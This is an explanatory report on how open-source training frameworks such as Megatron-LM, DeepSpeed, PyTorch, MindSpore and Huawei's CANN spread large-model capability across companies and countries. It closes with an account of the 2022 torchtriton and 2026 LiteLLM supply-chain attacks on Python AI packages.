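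Nvidia's method for splitting models took only a few lines of additional PyTorch. Earlier tools had required researchers to rewrite the model and rely on custom compilers. Nvidia's team inserted a few communication steps into an ordinary PyTorch transformer and defined how automatic differentiation should handle each one in the backward pass. They also published their finding that, in one family of language models, quality got worse as size grew until they moved a step that rescales the numbers within each layer. A team that didn't know this could have used a great deal of computing power to train a disappointing model.

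Slicing every layer across thousands of chips involves too much communication. A team can instead give each chip different layers and pass the examples from chip to chip, as on an assembly line. With four chips and one big batch of examples, each chip would work a quarter of the time. If the team cuts the batch into 16 parts, the batch takes 19 steps and each chip works for 16 of them, or 84% of the time. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, combined both methods with full copies of the model. They ran training steps for a model with a trillion adjustable numbers on 3,072 GPUs, at 52% of the chips' theoretical top speed.

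Microsoft's DeepSpeed removes the waste in the simple method of keeping a full copy of the model on every chip. If eight chips train a model of 10 billion adjustable numbers with full copies, each needs 160 gigabytes to store the same data as the others. ZeRO, the method behind DeepSpeed, can give each chip a 20-gigabyte share and have the chips send each other the missing pieces as needed. The chips have to communicate more, but the user doesn't have to work out how to slice the model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, reported using this method to train models of up to 13 billion adjustable numbers, larger than Nvidia's, and noted that slicing is harder for scientists to apply. According to *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020), PyTorch users could replace PyTorch's own tool for running copies with DeepSpeed.

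### Copying GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would require 88 of the 32-gigabyte chips to hold. OpenAI published a paper about the model but did not release its weights or the software that trained it.

Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about, and Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises the results as they stood in 2022. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. But the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and share the weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took two years. Most of the developers outside Google and DeepMind had built on Nvidia's code:

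| Model | Developer | Main training software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a research collective of volunteers | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Megatron-LM |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| Gopher and Chinchilla | DeepMind | JAX and Haiku |
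| PaLM | Google | JAX and T5X |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | MindSpore, a Chinese framework |

Meta wrote most of PyTorch and could have built its own version of Megatron-LM, so its choice to use the free code suggests that free tools save time even for teams that don't need them. The table doesn't show how many of the projects would have failed without the code. Cottier also studied mostly projects that succeeded, so the study provides little evidence about groups that had the same free code and failed.

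EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a model about a ninth of the size, because the company that had promised it free GPUs ran into budget limits and a chip shortage. Cottier concluded that getting enough compute was the biggest obstacle for everyone who tried, followed by finding people with the right engineering experience. He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, nobody had publicly developed a model like GPT-3 except machine learning companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one. Even BLOOM, which had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries according to Linåker and colleagues, used a French public supercomputer and had a company at its center.

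Cottier also ranked the things that had helped, putting publicity about what GPT-3 could do first, compute that somebody else paid for second, and free tools for large-scale training third. The order is his judgement from a handful of cases, but his estimates of time saved are consistent with it. He guessed that GPT-3's publication brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code as well, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. The most capable laboratories already had their own code, but until the GPT-3 paper came out they lacked evidence that spending millions of dollars on a much larger model would pay off.

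### What the saving comes to

Cottier estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a model like GPT-3, with a 90% range of 64% to 98%. Free code that did all the engineers' work would therefore save 13% of that cost, or between 2% and 36% across the range. The Rethink Priorities summary also puts compute at 16 times salaries, or 94% of the combined cost, which would reduce the saving to 6%.

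Engineers still have work to do when they use free code, so the real saving on salaries is smaller. One of EleutherAI's main developers told Cottier that he was glad to have Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, but that adapting them was slow and frustrating. By this calculation, free training code hardly matters.

The calculation, however, leaves out the difficulty of hiring and the risk of failure. It counts people at their salaries, which assumes that a team can hire them. Cottier thought a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of adjustable numbers, and in 2020 very few people in the world had any. A university with $10 million for chips and nobody who could keep them running would probably have wasted the money. As an invented example, if free code raised a $10 million project's chance of producing a working model from one in ten to one in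 two, the average amount spent for each working model would fall from $100 million to $20 million, with no change in salaries.

Good code also saves compute. If a team's own software runs its chips at 30% of their top speed and free software runs them at 50%, switching to the free software cuts the chip time for the same training run to three fifths. The compute bill in the example drops from $8.7 million to $5.2 million. That saves 35% of the whole budget, nearly three times as much as eliminating all salaries would.

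Cottier's other estimates also allow for money to make up for some lack of skill. He thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failures and less efficient code, and four people with two years of combined experience would be enough.

The fall in cost between GPT-3 and OPT-175B shows how hard it is to isolate the contribution of software. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, about a seventh as much. Meta's newer GPUs were up to six times as cost-efficient, which could account for nearly all of the difference. Meta also used a core team of 11 people, while OpenAI had 25. Free tools and published methods may have reduced the number of people Meta needed, but a second team usually needs fewer people than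 the first because it knows the goal is reachable.

### The diffusion cascade

In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, one developer has a model that nobody else fully knows how to make. Others publish part of what is needed to make it, such as training tools, smaller models, datasets and details of their methods. Each of these makes the next one easier to produce, until somebody can build the whole model and perhaps give it away.

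Nvidia's original Megatron model closely followed GPT-2, whose design OpenAI had published. Nvidia then released its training code. After OpenAI kept the tools behind GPT-3 to itself, Narayanan and colleagues developed and published their own method for training models of that size. EleutherAI adapted Nvidia's code into its own free training library, GPT-NeoX, and assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text. Meta used Nvidia's code and part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. OpenAI slowed this process by withholding its tools, but it could not stop others from developing replacements.

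Cottier scored the published items from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up the cascade. Training tools got a 5, accumulated details from papers a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each. His overall ranking put tools third because it also included publicity and sponsored compute, which developers don't publish for others to build on.

The cascade ended in the release of weights, which expanded access for far more people than the code had. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run a model like GPT-3 on their own once they could get the weights of OPT-175B or BLOOM. Running BLOOM on rented machines for a day cost about $240 and produced about 150 million words. Cottier expected that more people already had access to the weights of OPT-175B than had ever worked on training a similar model. Free code helped create the weights, but most people who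 benefited from them never trained a model.

### Public code in 2025 and 2026

Training a model like GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained one at the full 1.5 billion size in 24 hours on eight GPUs for $672, compared with the $43,000 that Leahy's computing would have cost five years earlier. Karpathy wrote his program in C and CUDA without PyTorch, which shows that a skilled programmer who wants to train only one kind of model doesn't need a framework. In October 2025 he published nanochat, a compact program that takes a beginner through every stage of building a small chatbot in about four hours, for about $100. It is an excellent way to learn how such systems work, though the resulting chatbot is about as clever as a young child.

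Public code for larger models has improved too. In February 2025 DeepSeek published some of the software it had used to train its models, including fast kernels for attention and matrix multiplication, a communication library for spreading a model over many chips, and a pipeline schedule that passes work in both directions to reduce idle time. This software addresses the same problems as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its complete training program.

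A month earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length. In this method, the model attempts each problem many times, perhaps 16, and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The software is hard to build because the same chips, or neighbouring ones, must both generate huge numbers of attempts and train on them. Free libraries such as ByteDance's verl and Hugging Face's TRL coordinate the two steps.

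Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley used verl to reproduce part of its behaviour for less than $30. Their small model, TinyZero, learned to check and revise its own attempts at a number puzzle. The group started from weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had published, so it didn't have to train a language model first. The replication showed that the method worked at small scale, but it didn't produce a model like R1, because TinyZero was good at little besides the puzzle. Meanwhile, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

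Open-weight models as a group have trailed the frontier by less than OPT-175B did when it came out two years after GPT-3. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Free code explains only part of that short delay, since the companies involved have thousands of chips and strong engineers. They may also have trained on the outputs of American models. This practice, called distillation, requires neither the original model's code nor its weights, and Qian's contacts in Washington wanted to restrict it.

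### What the leading laboratories keep

The gap between public code and private methods matters more if better methods now drive progress more than bigger machines do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that they do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, he said on 4 December that much of the recent improvement in models came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. He added that compute was still an important foundation for AI research.

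Some of the evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own record of it the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the same site's report on his article, gives the figures he compared, with scores from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests:

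| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, so the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 must have come mostly from later training. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than any of them but scored below o1. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had similar pretraining losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Anyone can download a library for reinforcement learning, but the laboratories keep private the problems they train on, the checks they use and the settings that work at scale.

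Public methods have also improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published recipe and the public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better recipes had cut the compute needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 3.7, and better text had cut it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, a small run in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than one in 2019 for the same results. The larger gain came from data, which frameworks don't include.

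Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, at least 10,000 times fewer than a model like GPT-3. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that small runs could miss a lot because many new methods help much more in big runs. In his hypothetical example, a design change makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A university group testing this change on its own chips would probably drop it, while a company with a large cluster would adopt it and might never tell anyone.

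Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. The exponents are rough guesses. If they are about right, an outside group with the same number of equally good researchers as a leading laboratory, the same free code and 1% of the compute would progress at about 13% of the laboratory's speed (0.01^0.45). Coding agents that doubled the group's research labour would raise that to about 18%, provided the laboratory didn't have them too. To match the laboratory without more chips, the group would need about 43 times as much research labour as the laboratory.

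## Do free frameworks narrow the gap between countries?

Engineers can use a free framework as soon as they download it, but their country still needs chips, electricity, data, and people who know how to train models.

Countries lack different items on this list. China has plenty of electricity and many engineers, but American export rules limit which chips it can buy. In *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) report that Chinese manufacturers sell server-scale machines that use many more chips and more power to rival Nvidia's. Cheap electricity therefore makes up for some of the weakness of each chip, but not for the shortage of chips. In mid-2025 only one Chinese company, SMIC, could make chips at the advanced 7-nanometer scale, and Huawei had access to as much as 70% of its capacity.

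### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) introduces his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. He argues that a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, gives the biggest advantage to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy.

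Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country develops a technology that raises a company's productivity by 12%, and a fifth of its companies adopt it. If all companies are the same size, national productivity rises by 2.4%. A second country gets an older version that raises productivity by only 10%, but half of its companies adopt it, so its national productivity rises by 5%.

Ding cites Japan in the computer age as a warning. According to China Leadership Monitor, Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with American ones in productivity growth, but those that relied on it fell far behind.

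In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) argued that China has a "diffusion deficit". He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into measures of innovation and diffusion. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Averaging ranks is crude, and the result depends on which indicators he put in each group.

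Jeffrey Ding's evidence on skills is more direct. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, which he uses as a minimum standard for good AI teaching. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends increasing the supply of AI engineers through community colleges and skill certificates, and says the United States is better placed than China to build such "skill infrastructure".

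Free frameworks give every country the same tools, so the number of people who can use those tools well matters more. If Ding is right, the United States could give away PyTorch and still end up ahead of other countries, as long as it trained more people to use it and more of its companies employed them.

Ding acknowledged that China is quick to adopt consumer technology such as mobile payments, but argued that its businesses were slow to take up cloud computing, industrial robots and industrial software. People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026) reports that 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 17.6% a year earlier. This count of individual users doesn't show whether businesses have become quicker to adopt the technologies Ding discussed.

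A stronger objection comes from *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, the same commission that heard Ding's testimony. It describes how deploying open models in Chinese factories generates industrial data that developers can use to improve the models. Export controls on chips do little to stop this, because open models have reduced the computing power that factories need. If factories are adopting AI on a large scale, China's diffusion deficit may be closing in manufacturing, where it matters most. Much of Ding's evidence on Chinese businesses dates from 2021 or earlier, so newer adoption figures for each industry would do the most to settle the disagreement.

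Ding also limits his claim to long-run economic growth. He accepts that leading in innovation may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains.

### Why China built its own frameworks

Baidu, China's largest search company, released its framework PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei made its own, MindSpore, open source in 2020. Like Google, Baidu had products that needed such software. Fear of losing American technology can't fully explain why Chinese companies built their own frameworks, because Baidu released PaddlePaddle years before the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

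Huawei had a more urgent reason. In 2019 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist and later barred TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, from making Huawei's chips. Huawei designs its own AI chips, called Ascend, and wanted software that would make full use of them.

The Chinese government also had strategic reasons to welcome domestic frameworks. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, calls frameworks the "operating systems" of an economy based on AI in its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*. It compares the pairing of a framework and a chip to that of Windows and Intel, which shaped the personal computer industry for decades. If the comparison holds, a country that relies on foreign frameworks may end up relying on foreign chips too.

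The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft owns Windows and can decide who gets it, whereas nobody can take back a copy of PyTorch. Chang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the US government could cut China off from PyTorch. In line with this, the Chinese state announced three national chip funds worth a total of 683 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) and left frameworks to the big technology companies.

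### How many people use PaddlePaddle and MindSpore?

In January 2022 CAICT compared the leading frameworks on GitHub. Stars are a rough measure of interest, since any user can give one to a project they like:

| Framework | Changes to the code | Contributors | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 124,494 | 3,056 | 163,000 |
| PyTorch | 43,390 | 2,137 | 53,700 |
| MindSpore | 37,308 | 267 | 2,700 |
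| PaddlePaddle | 33,753 | 524 | 17,500 |

On GitHub, MindSpore's developers had made almost as many changes as PyTorch's, but MindSpore had a twentieth as many stars. Huawei was developing the framework actively but attracting few outsiders. MindSpore did better on Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub, where it had 774 contributors and 6,100 stars.

Estimates of PaddlePaddle's and MindSpore's shares of the Chinese market contradict each other. Omdia's *中国人工智能框架市场调研报告* (2023) presents a 2022 survey of 531 people in China who worked with or studied AI, in which PyTorch and TensorFlow were used far more than PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, which were used about equally. Omdia's analysts praised MindSpore on many other measures, so they had no obvious reason to understate its use. But according to Baidu Tech Salon's *2022 Deep Learning Platform Development Report Released at Global Digital Economy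 Conference*, a 2022 CAICT report ranked PaddlePaddle first in China by scale of application. Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* reported that MindSpore had nearly 30% of the Chinese market in 2024.

The estimates may measure different things. A large customer that buys a complete Huawei system with MindSpore installed could count toward MindSpore's market share even if few programmers elsewhere choose the framework. MindSpore does have serious industrial users. The Chinese news site 环球网 reported that a design institute of COMAC, the state aircraft maker, used it to build an AI system for designing wing sections.

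Programmers still seem to choose American-born frameworks more often. When Chang and colleagues searched Gitee in 2025, they found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, even though Huawei develops MindSpore on that site.

Huawei now supports PyTorch alongside its own framework, MindSpore. In its May 2026 report, MindSpore (2026) announced a new community called Ascend for PyTorch and described parts of MindSpore that now work as add-ons for PyTorch users. One of them, HyperParallel, speeds up training across many chips, and users can turn it on by adding one line to their settings. MindSpore still has 355 member organizations, but some of its best engineering now makes PyTorch run better on Huawei's chips.

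### Opening Huawei's chip software

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is the layer between a framework and an Ascend chip. It had a bad reputation. In mid-2025 Chang and colleagues described frequent random crashes from which the system couldn't recover. Developers also had to make significant changes to move a model from one generation of Ascend chip to the next. DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip of the time inadequate for training.

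Until recently Huawei dealt with such problems partly by sending its own engineers to big customers such as Baidu and Tencent, according to research by Epoch AI cited in TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. It can't do that for thousands of small companies. If the code is public, those companies' engineers can find the cause of a crash themselves and perhaps fix it for everyone.

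In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open-source CANN (Xinhua, *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem*, 2025). For some components, however, it planned to open only the interfaces, meaning the commands other programs use, and not the code behind them (The Digital Insider, *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025*, 2025). By February 2026 Huawei was describing the opening as finished, with Ascend support in more than 50 outside projects, including PyTorch and vLLM (GMT8 Press, *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access*, 2026).

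Huawei said then that Ascend had 4 million developers. In September, a Huawei executive said that CANN's open-source community had just over 5,200 monthly active users, according to 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026). That number is more useful, because the 4 million presumably includes anyone who has ever signed up. The executive also said that outside developers in the community now outnumbered Huawei's own, and that developers had pretrained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend chips.

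Huawei is also training people, which Ding thinks is the most important part of diffusion. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) describes university courses built around CANN, free cloud computers for practice, online contests and an AI assistant that writes and debugs kernels. Some of Huawei's partner companies have already hired developers from the community. Nvidia benefited for years from students who learned CUDA, and Huawei is trying to benefit in the same way in China.

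### Easier to join and easier to leave

Chinese chip makers gain customers when their chips run PyTorch, because customers can keep their code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would save 20 million yuan by replacing its Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. Rewriting its models for MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, and retraining its staff would cost 30 million, so it stays with Nvidia. If a Huawei plug-in lets PyTorch code run on Ascend, and adapting the code costs only 5 million, the company switches and saves 15 million.

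The next year, Nvidia is allowed to sell better chips in China, and moving back to Nvidia would save the company 8 million yuan. Its code is still in PyTorch, so the move costs 5 million again and the company goes back. If it had rewritten everything for MindSpore, returning would cost 30 million, and it would stay with Huawei. Because PyTorch makes switching cheaper in both directions, it helps Huawei win customers but also makes it easier for them to leave.

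Huawei's plug-in for its Ascend chips, *torch-npu 2.14.0*, lets PyTorch call the chips directly and reuses as much of the original framework as it can. The Chinese white paper *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书* lists seamless compatibility with PyTorch among the signs that a chip's software is mature. The reason it gives is that customers used to ask whether a Chinese chip existed and now ask whether it is good to work with.

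Chinese companies have also become more involved in PyTorch itself. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 to tune the framework for Ascend (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the chip designer Cambricon and the financial technology company Ant Group also joined, according to PyTorch's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each received a seat on the governing board and another on the technical advisory council. More than 250 Chinese organizations contribute to the foundation's projects.

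Cambricon submits its changes to the main version of PyTorch first, a policy PyTorch calls "Upstream First". This way, Cambricon doesn't have to rework a private version after every update. It is also helping make the framework's general code independent of any particular chip. Some of that work will help its competitors, but Cambricon would otherwise have to keep working around code that developers wrote with Nvidia's chips in mind.

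Alibaba's and Ant's contributions at the Shanghai conference had less to do with chips. Alibaba's engineers explained how they run their Qwen models for huge numbers of users, and Ant's showed how to build a secure environment for AI agents from existing free software.

DeepSeek and Huawei have tried the same approach one level lower in the software stack. On 30 September 2026 they released free libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, described in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. One does matrix multiplication and another moves data between chips, and both use the same commands as DeepSeek's earlier libraries for Nvidia chips. TechRadar reported that the Ascend version of the matrix library had 515 stars on GitHub, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version. The comparison is unfair because the Nvidia version had been out for about a year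 and a half longer. But the new libraries also work only on Huawei's latest chips, which few outsiders have.

All this ties Chinese developers to a standard they share with everyone else. Chinese students learn the same commands as American ones, and when PyTorch's maintainers add an operation, Huawei and Cambricon need kernels for it. Chinese companies can influence the standard through the PyTorch Foundation, but so can Nvidia, AMD and Google.

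### Europe

Chang and colleagues studied China partly because some Europeans want a "EuroStack", a European supply of everything from chips to applications. China's experience suggests that building a separate European framework would be a poor use of money. Baidu and Huawei had a large home market and a government that wanted their frameworks to succeed, yet Chinese programmers mostly stayed with PyTorch.

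Mark Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation, made a similar argument to Tech.eu. He opposes regional versions of open-source software and thinks countries should run the shared version on their own machines, in line with their own rules. His foundation would lose members and contributors if Europe built its own version, but he is right that separate versions would duplicate work, since each needs its own kernels and maintainers. European companies already rely heavily on PyTorch. Tech.eu names the French model developer Mistral, the image-model company Black Forest Labs and the defense company Helsing among the leaders in open AI.

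European organizations are also getting a say in the project. The foundation's new members in the winter of 2025–26 included the University of Leicester and the engineering start-up Emmi AI (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). South Korea's government joined as well, through its agency for promoting the IT industry.

PyTorch can protect Europe from depending on one software company, but Mistral still trains its largest model on Nvidia's chips. Europe has some leverage over hardware because key suppliers of chipmaking equipment are based there. Chang and colleagues note that Europe still lags in developing and deploying the most advanced AI.

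### India, Vietnam and Tanzania

Many people in India use machine learning frameworks, but fewer build them. Red Hat and Hugging Face held an evening of technical talks in Bengaluru that drew more than 170 people. In a September 2026 article about the event for PyTorch, Sumantro Mukherjee of Red Hat said that India had plenty of people using AI systems, and that the opportunity was to get more of them to build and maintain the underlying kernels, profilers and communication software. His employer wants more contributors, and he does not say how many India has now.

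Maintainers matter to a country because they influence which problems get fixed first. They also gain skills that are hard to learn from outside the project, such as making a model run efficiently across hundreds of chips. Viettel, Vietnam's state-owned telecom company, has some of these skills. One of its engineers spoke at the Shanghai conference about building a system to run large models for many users, starting from bare machines.

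A poorer country can also benefit from a framework that its own developers don't use. CAICT describes an app that American university researchers built with TensorFlow and tested in parts of Tanzania. They trained a model on many labelled photographs of cassava, a staple crop. A farmer points a phone at a leaf, and the app identifies the disease and suggests treatment. Farmers need only a phone to use the app, and Tanzania doesn't need its own data center or AI engineers.

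By Ding's reasoning, this is valuable because it spreads the technology into an industry where many people work. But Tanzania gained the use of a model without the ability to make one. If the American team lost its funding, somebody in Tanzania would need the code, the photographs and the training to keep the app accurate as new diseases appeared.

Framework contributions and trained models are concentrated in countries that already had engineers and money. They are better evidence than download counts, which can't show how far most countries have progressed because they don't record what people built.

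### Did America help its rivals or gain influence over them?

Withholding PyTorch's code would probably have slowed and inconvenienced Chinese companies more than it limited what they could build. They received years of American engineering at no cost, learned from it, and now train open-weight models only months behind the American frontier, so one could argue that American companies gave their country's rivals a free start. But China could also train large models without PyTorch. By early 2022, Huawei's partners had used MindSpore to train PanGu, with up to 200 billion parameters, and Baidu had used PaddlePaddle to train a model with 260 billion. Both were larger than GPT-3. Chinese engineers didn't start from nothing, since they had learned from the published designs of earlier frameworks.

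A second reading is that the releases gave the United States lasting influence. Engineers at Chinese chip makers now spend time fitting their products to PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and a Chinese programmer who knows PyTorch can move to an American company without learning new tools. Nvidia has benefited most. It shipped about 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, or 55% of the total, despite export controls, while Huawei shipped about 812,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

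But a government can't use this influence. The US government can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't decide what goes into PyTorch, and Chinese companies now have seats on PyTorch's board. Nvidia's position in China also depends more on its chips and CUDA than on any free framework. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts Chinese data center chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's.

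The two readings are compatible as long as that hardware gap lasts. PyTorch helped Chinese companies build good models, and most of them preferred to train on American chips. But PyTorch would also make it easy to leave Nvidia if Chinese chips became good enough. Huawei says its chips did part of the training for one of DeepSeek's V4 models, and it expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. If that happens, a company in Brazil or Indonesia could move its PyTorch code to Huawei's Ascend chips too, and PyTorch would help Huawei sell abroad as it helped Nvidia.

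## What can go wrong when everyone relies on the same code?

Chinese, American and European developers now mostly use the same framework, so they share its flaws and those of every smaller program it depends on. A mistake or malicious code in the framework or any of those programs can reach thousands of organizations before anyone notices.

Developers usually install Python software by typing a command that downloads a package, or bundle of code, from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public catalogue. Each package lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies, and the installer downloads those too, along with their own dependencies. Companies also run build systems that assemble and test software automatically, and many of these download the newest version of a package every time. An attacker who gets malicious code into one popular package can therefore reach the companies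 that use it without breaking into any of them. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

AI projects use many packages because a framework covers only part of the work. A company that builds a chatbot on PyTorch may also need packages for reading documents, loading weights, dividing the work among machines and passing some questions to another company's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it installs 12 packages, each of which needs four more, and each of those needs another four, for a total of 12 + 48 + 192 = 252. If every package has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tampered release in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 252 has one is 1 − 0.999^252, or about 22%. For the 12 packages the company chose, it is about 1%. Real packages share many of their dependencies, which lowers the total, but the company's engineers have probably never heard of most of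 the code they run.

### Tampered packages

In December 2022, an attacker targeted users of PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental build with the latest changes. The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer downloaded that one instead. According to PyTorch, anyone who installed the Linux nightly version through this installer between 25 and 30 December received the fake. It could send private files and login keys to the attacker, but only if the user's program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable version were not affected.

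PyTorch's maintainers learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December and published a warning the next day. They withdrew the affected versions, switched to a dependency with a different name and put a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. They did not say how many people had installed the fake package.

The attacks of 2026 were much larger. The worst involved LiteLLM, a free program that passes an application's requests to models from different companies, so it often has the keys for all of them. It isn't a framework, but many AI tools depend on it, so people can install it without meaning to. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP carried out the attack. On 19 March the group published a tampered version of Trivy, a free program that checks software for known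 flaws. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, which let the group steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March the group used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from the computers they ran on.

Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in two hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 in that time, so somewhat under half of all installations fetched a tampered version. The rest had presumably specified an older version in advance, which is called pinning. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, because 40 minutes at the normal rate would mean 68,000 installations, far fewer than the downloads PyPI counted.

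The first user report came after an hour and 19 minutes, partly because the attackers were careless. Their malware kept launching copies of itself until the computer crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. LiteLLM's developers paused new releases, hired Google's Mandiant security team and rebuilt their release system.

In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that another security company, CloudSEK, called the attack the biggest of its kind ever, but stressed that its count covered exposed organizations rather than confirmed break-ins. Deleting the package didn't end the danger, because a stolen key works until its owner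 cancels it.

LiteLLM's developers then made the same mistake. In May they accidentally published a master key to one of their internal tools. They took the file down but didn't cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to get control of LiteLLM's code, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Users downloaded the tampered version, which appeared on 21 October, about 49,000 times in around two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run on stolen Amazon accounts at the victims' expense. Australian police have charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

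Attackers also got into other AI packages in 2026, including PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training code (OSV, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*, 2026), Mistral's Python package (LiteLLM, *Security Update* on the May attacks), and Microsoft's Python framework for building AI agents (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026).

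| Date in 2026 | Package | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM | 119,000 downloads of tampered versions |
| 30 April (date of warning) | PyTorch Lightning | Two tampered versions |
| 11 May | Mistral's Python package | One of more than 170 packages in the same campaign |
| 21 October | LiteLLM | About 49,000 downloads of the tampered version |
| 17 November | Microsoft's Agent Framework | Two tampered versions of a package with about 193,000 downloads in a normal month |

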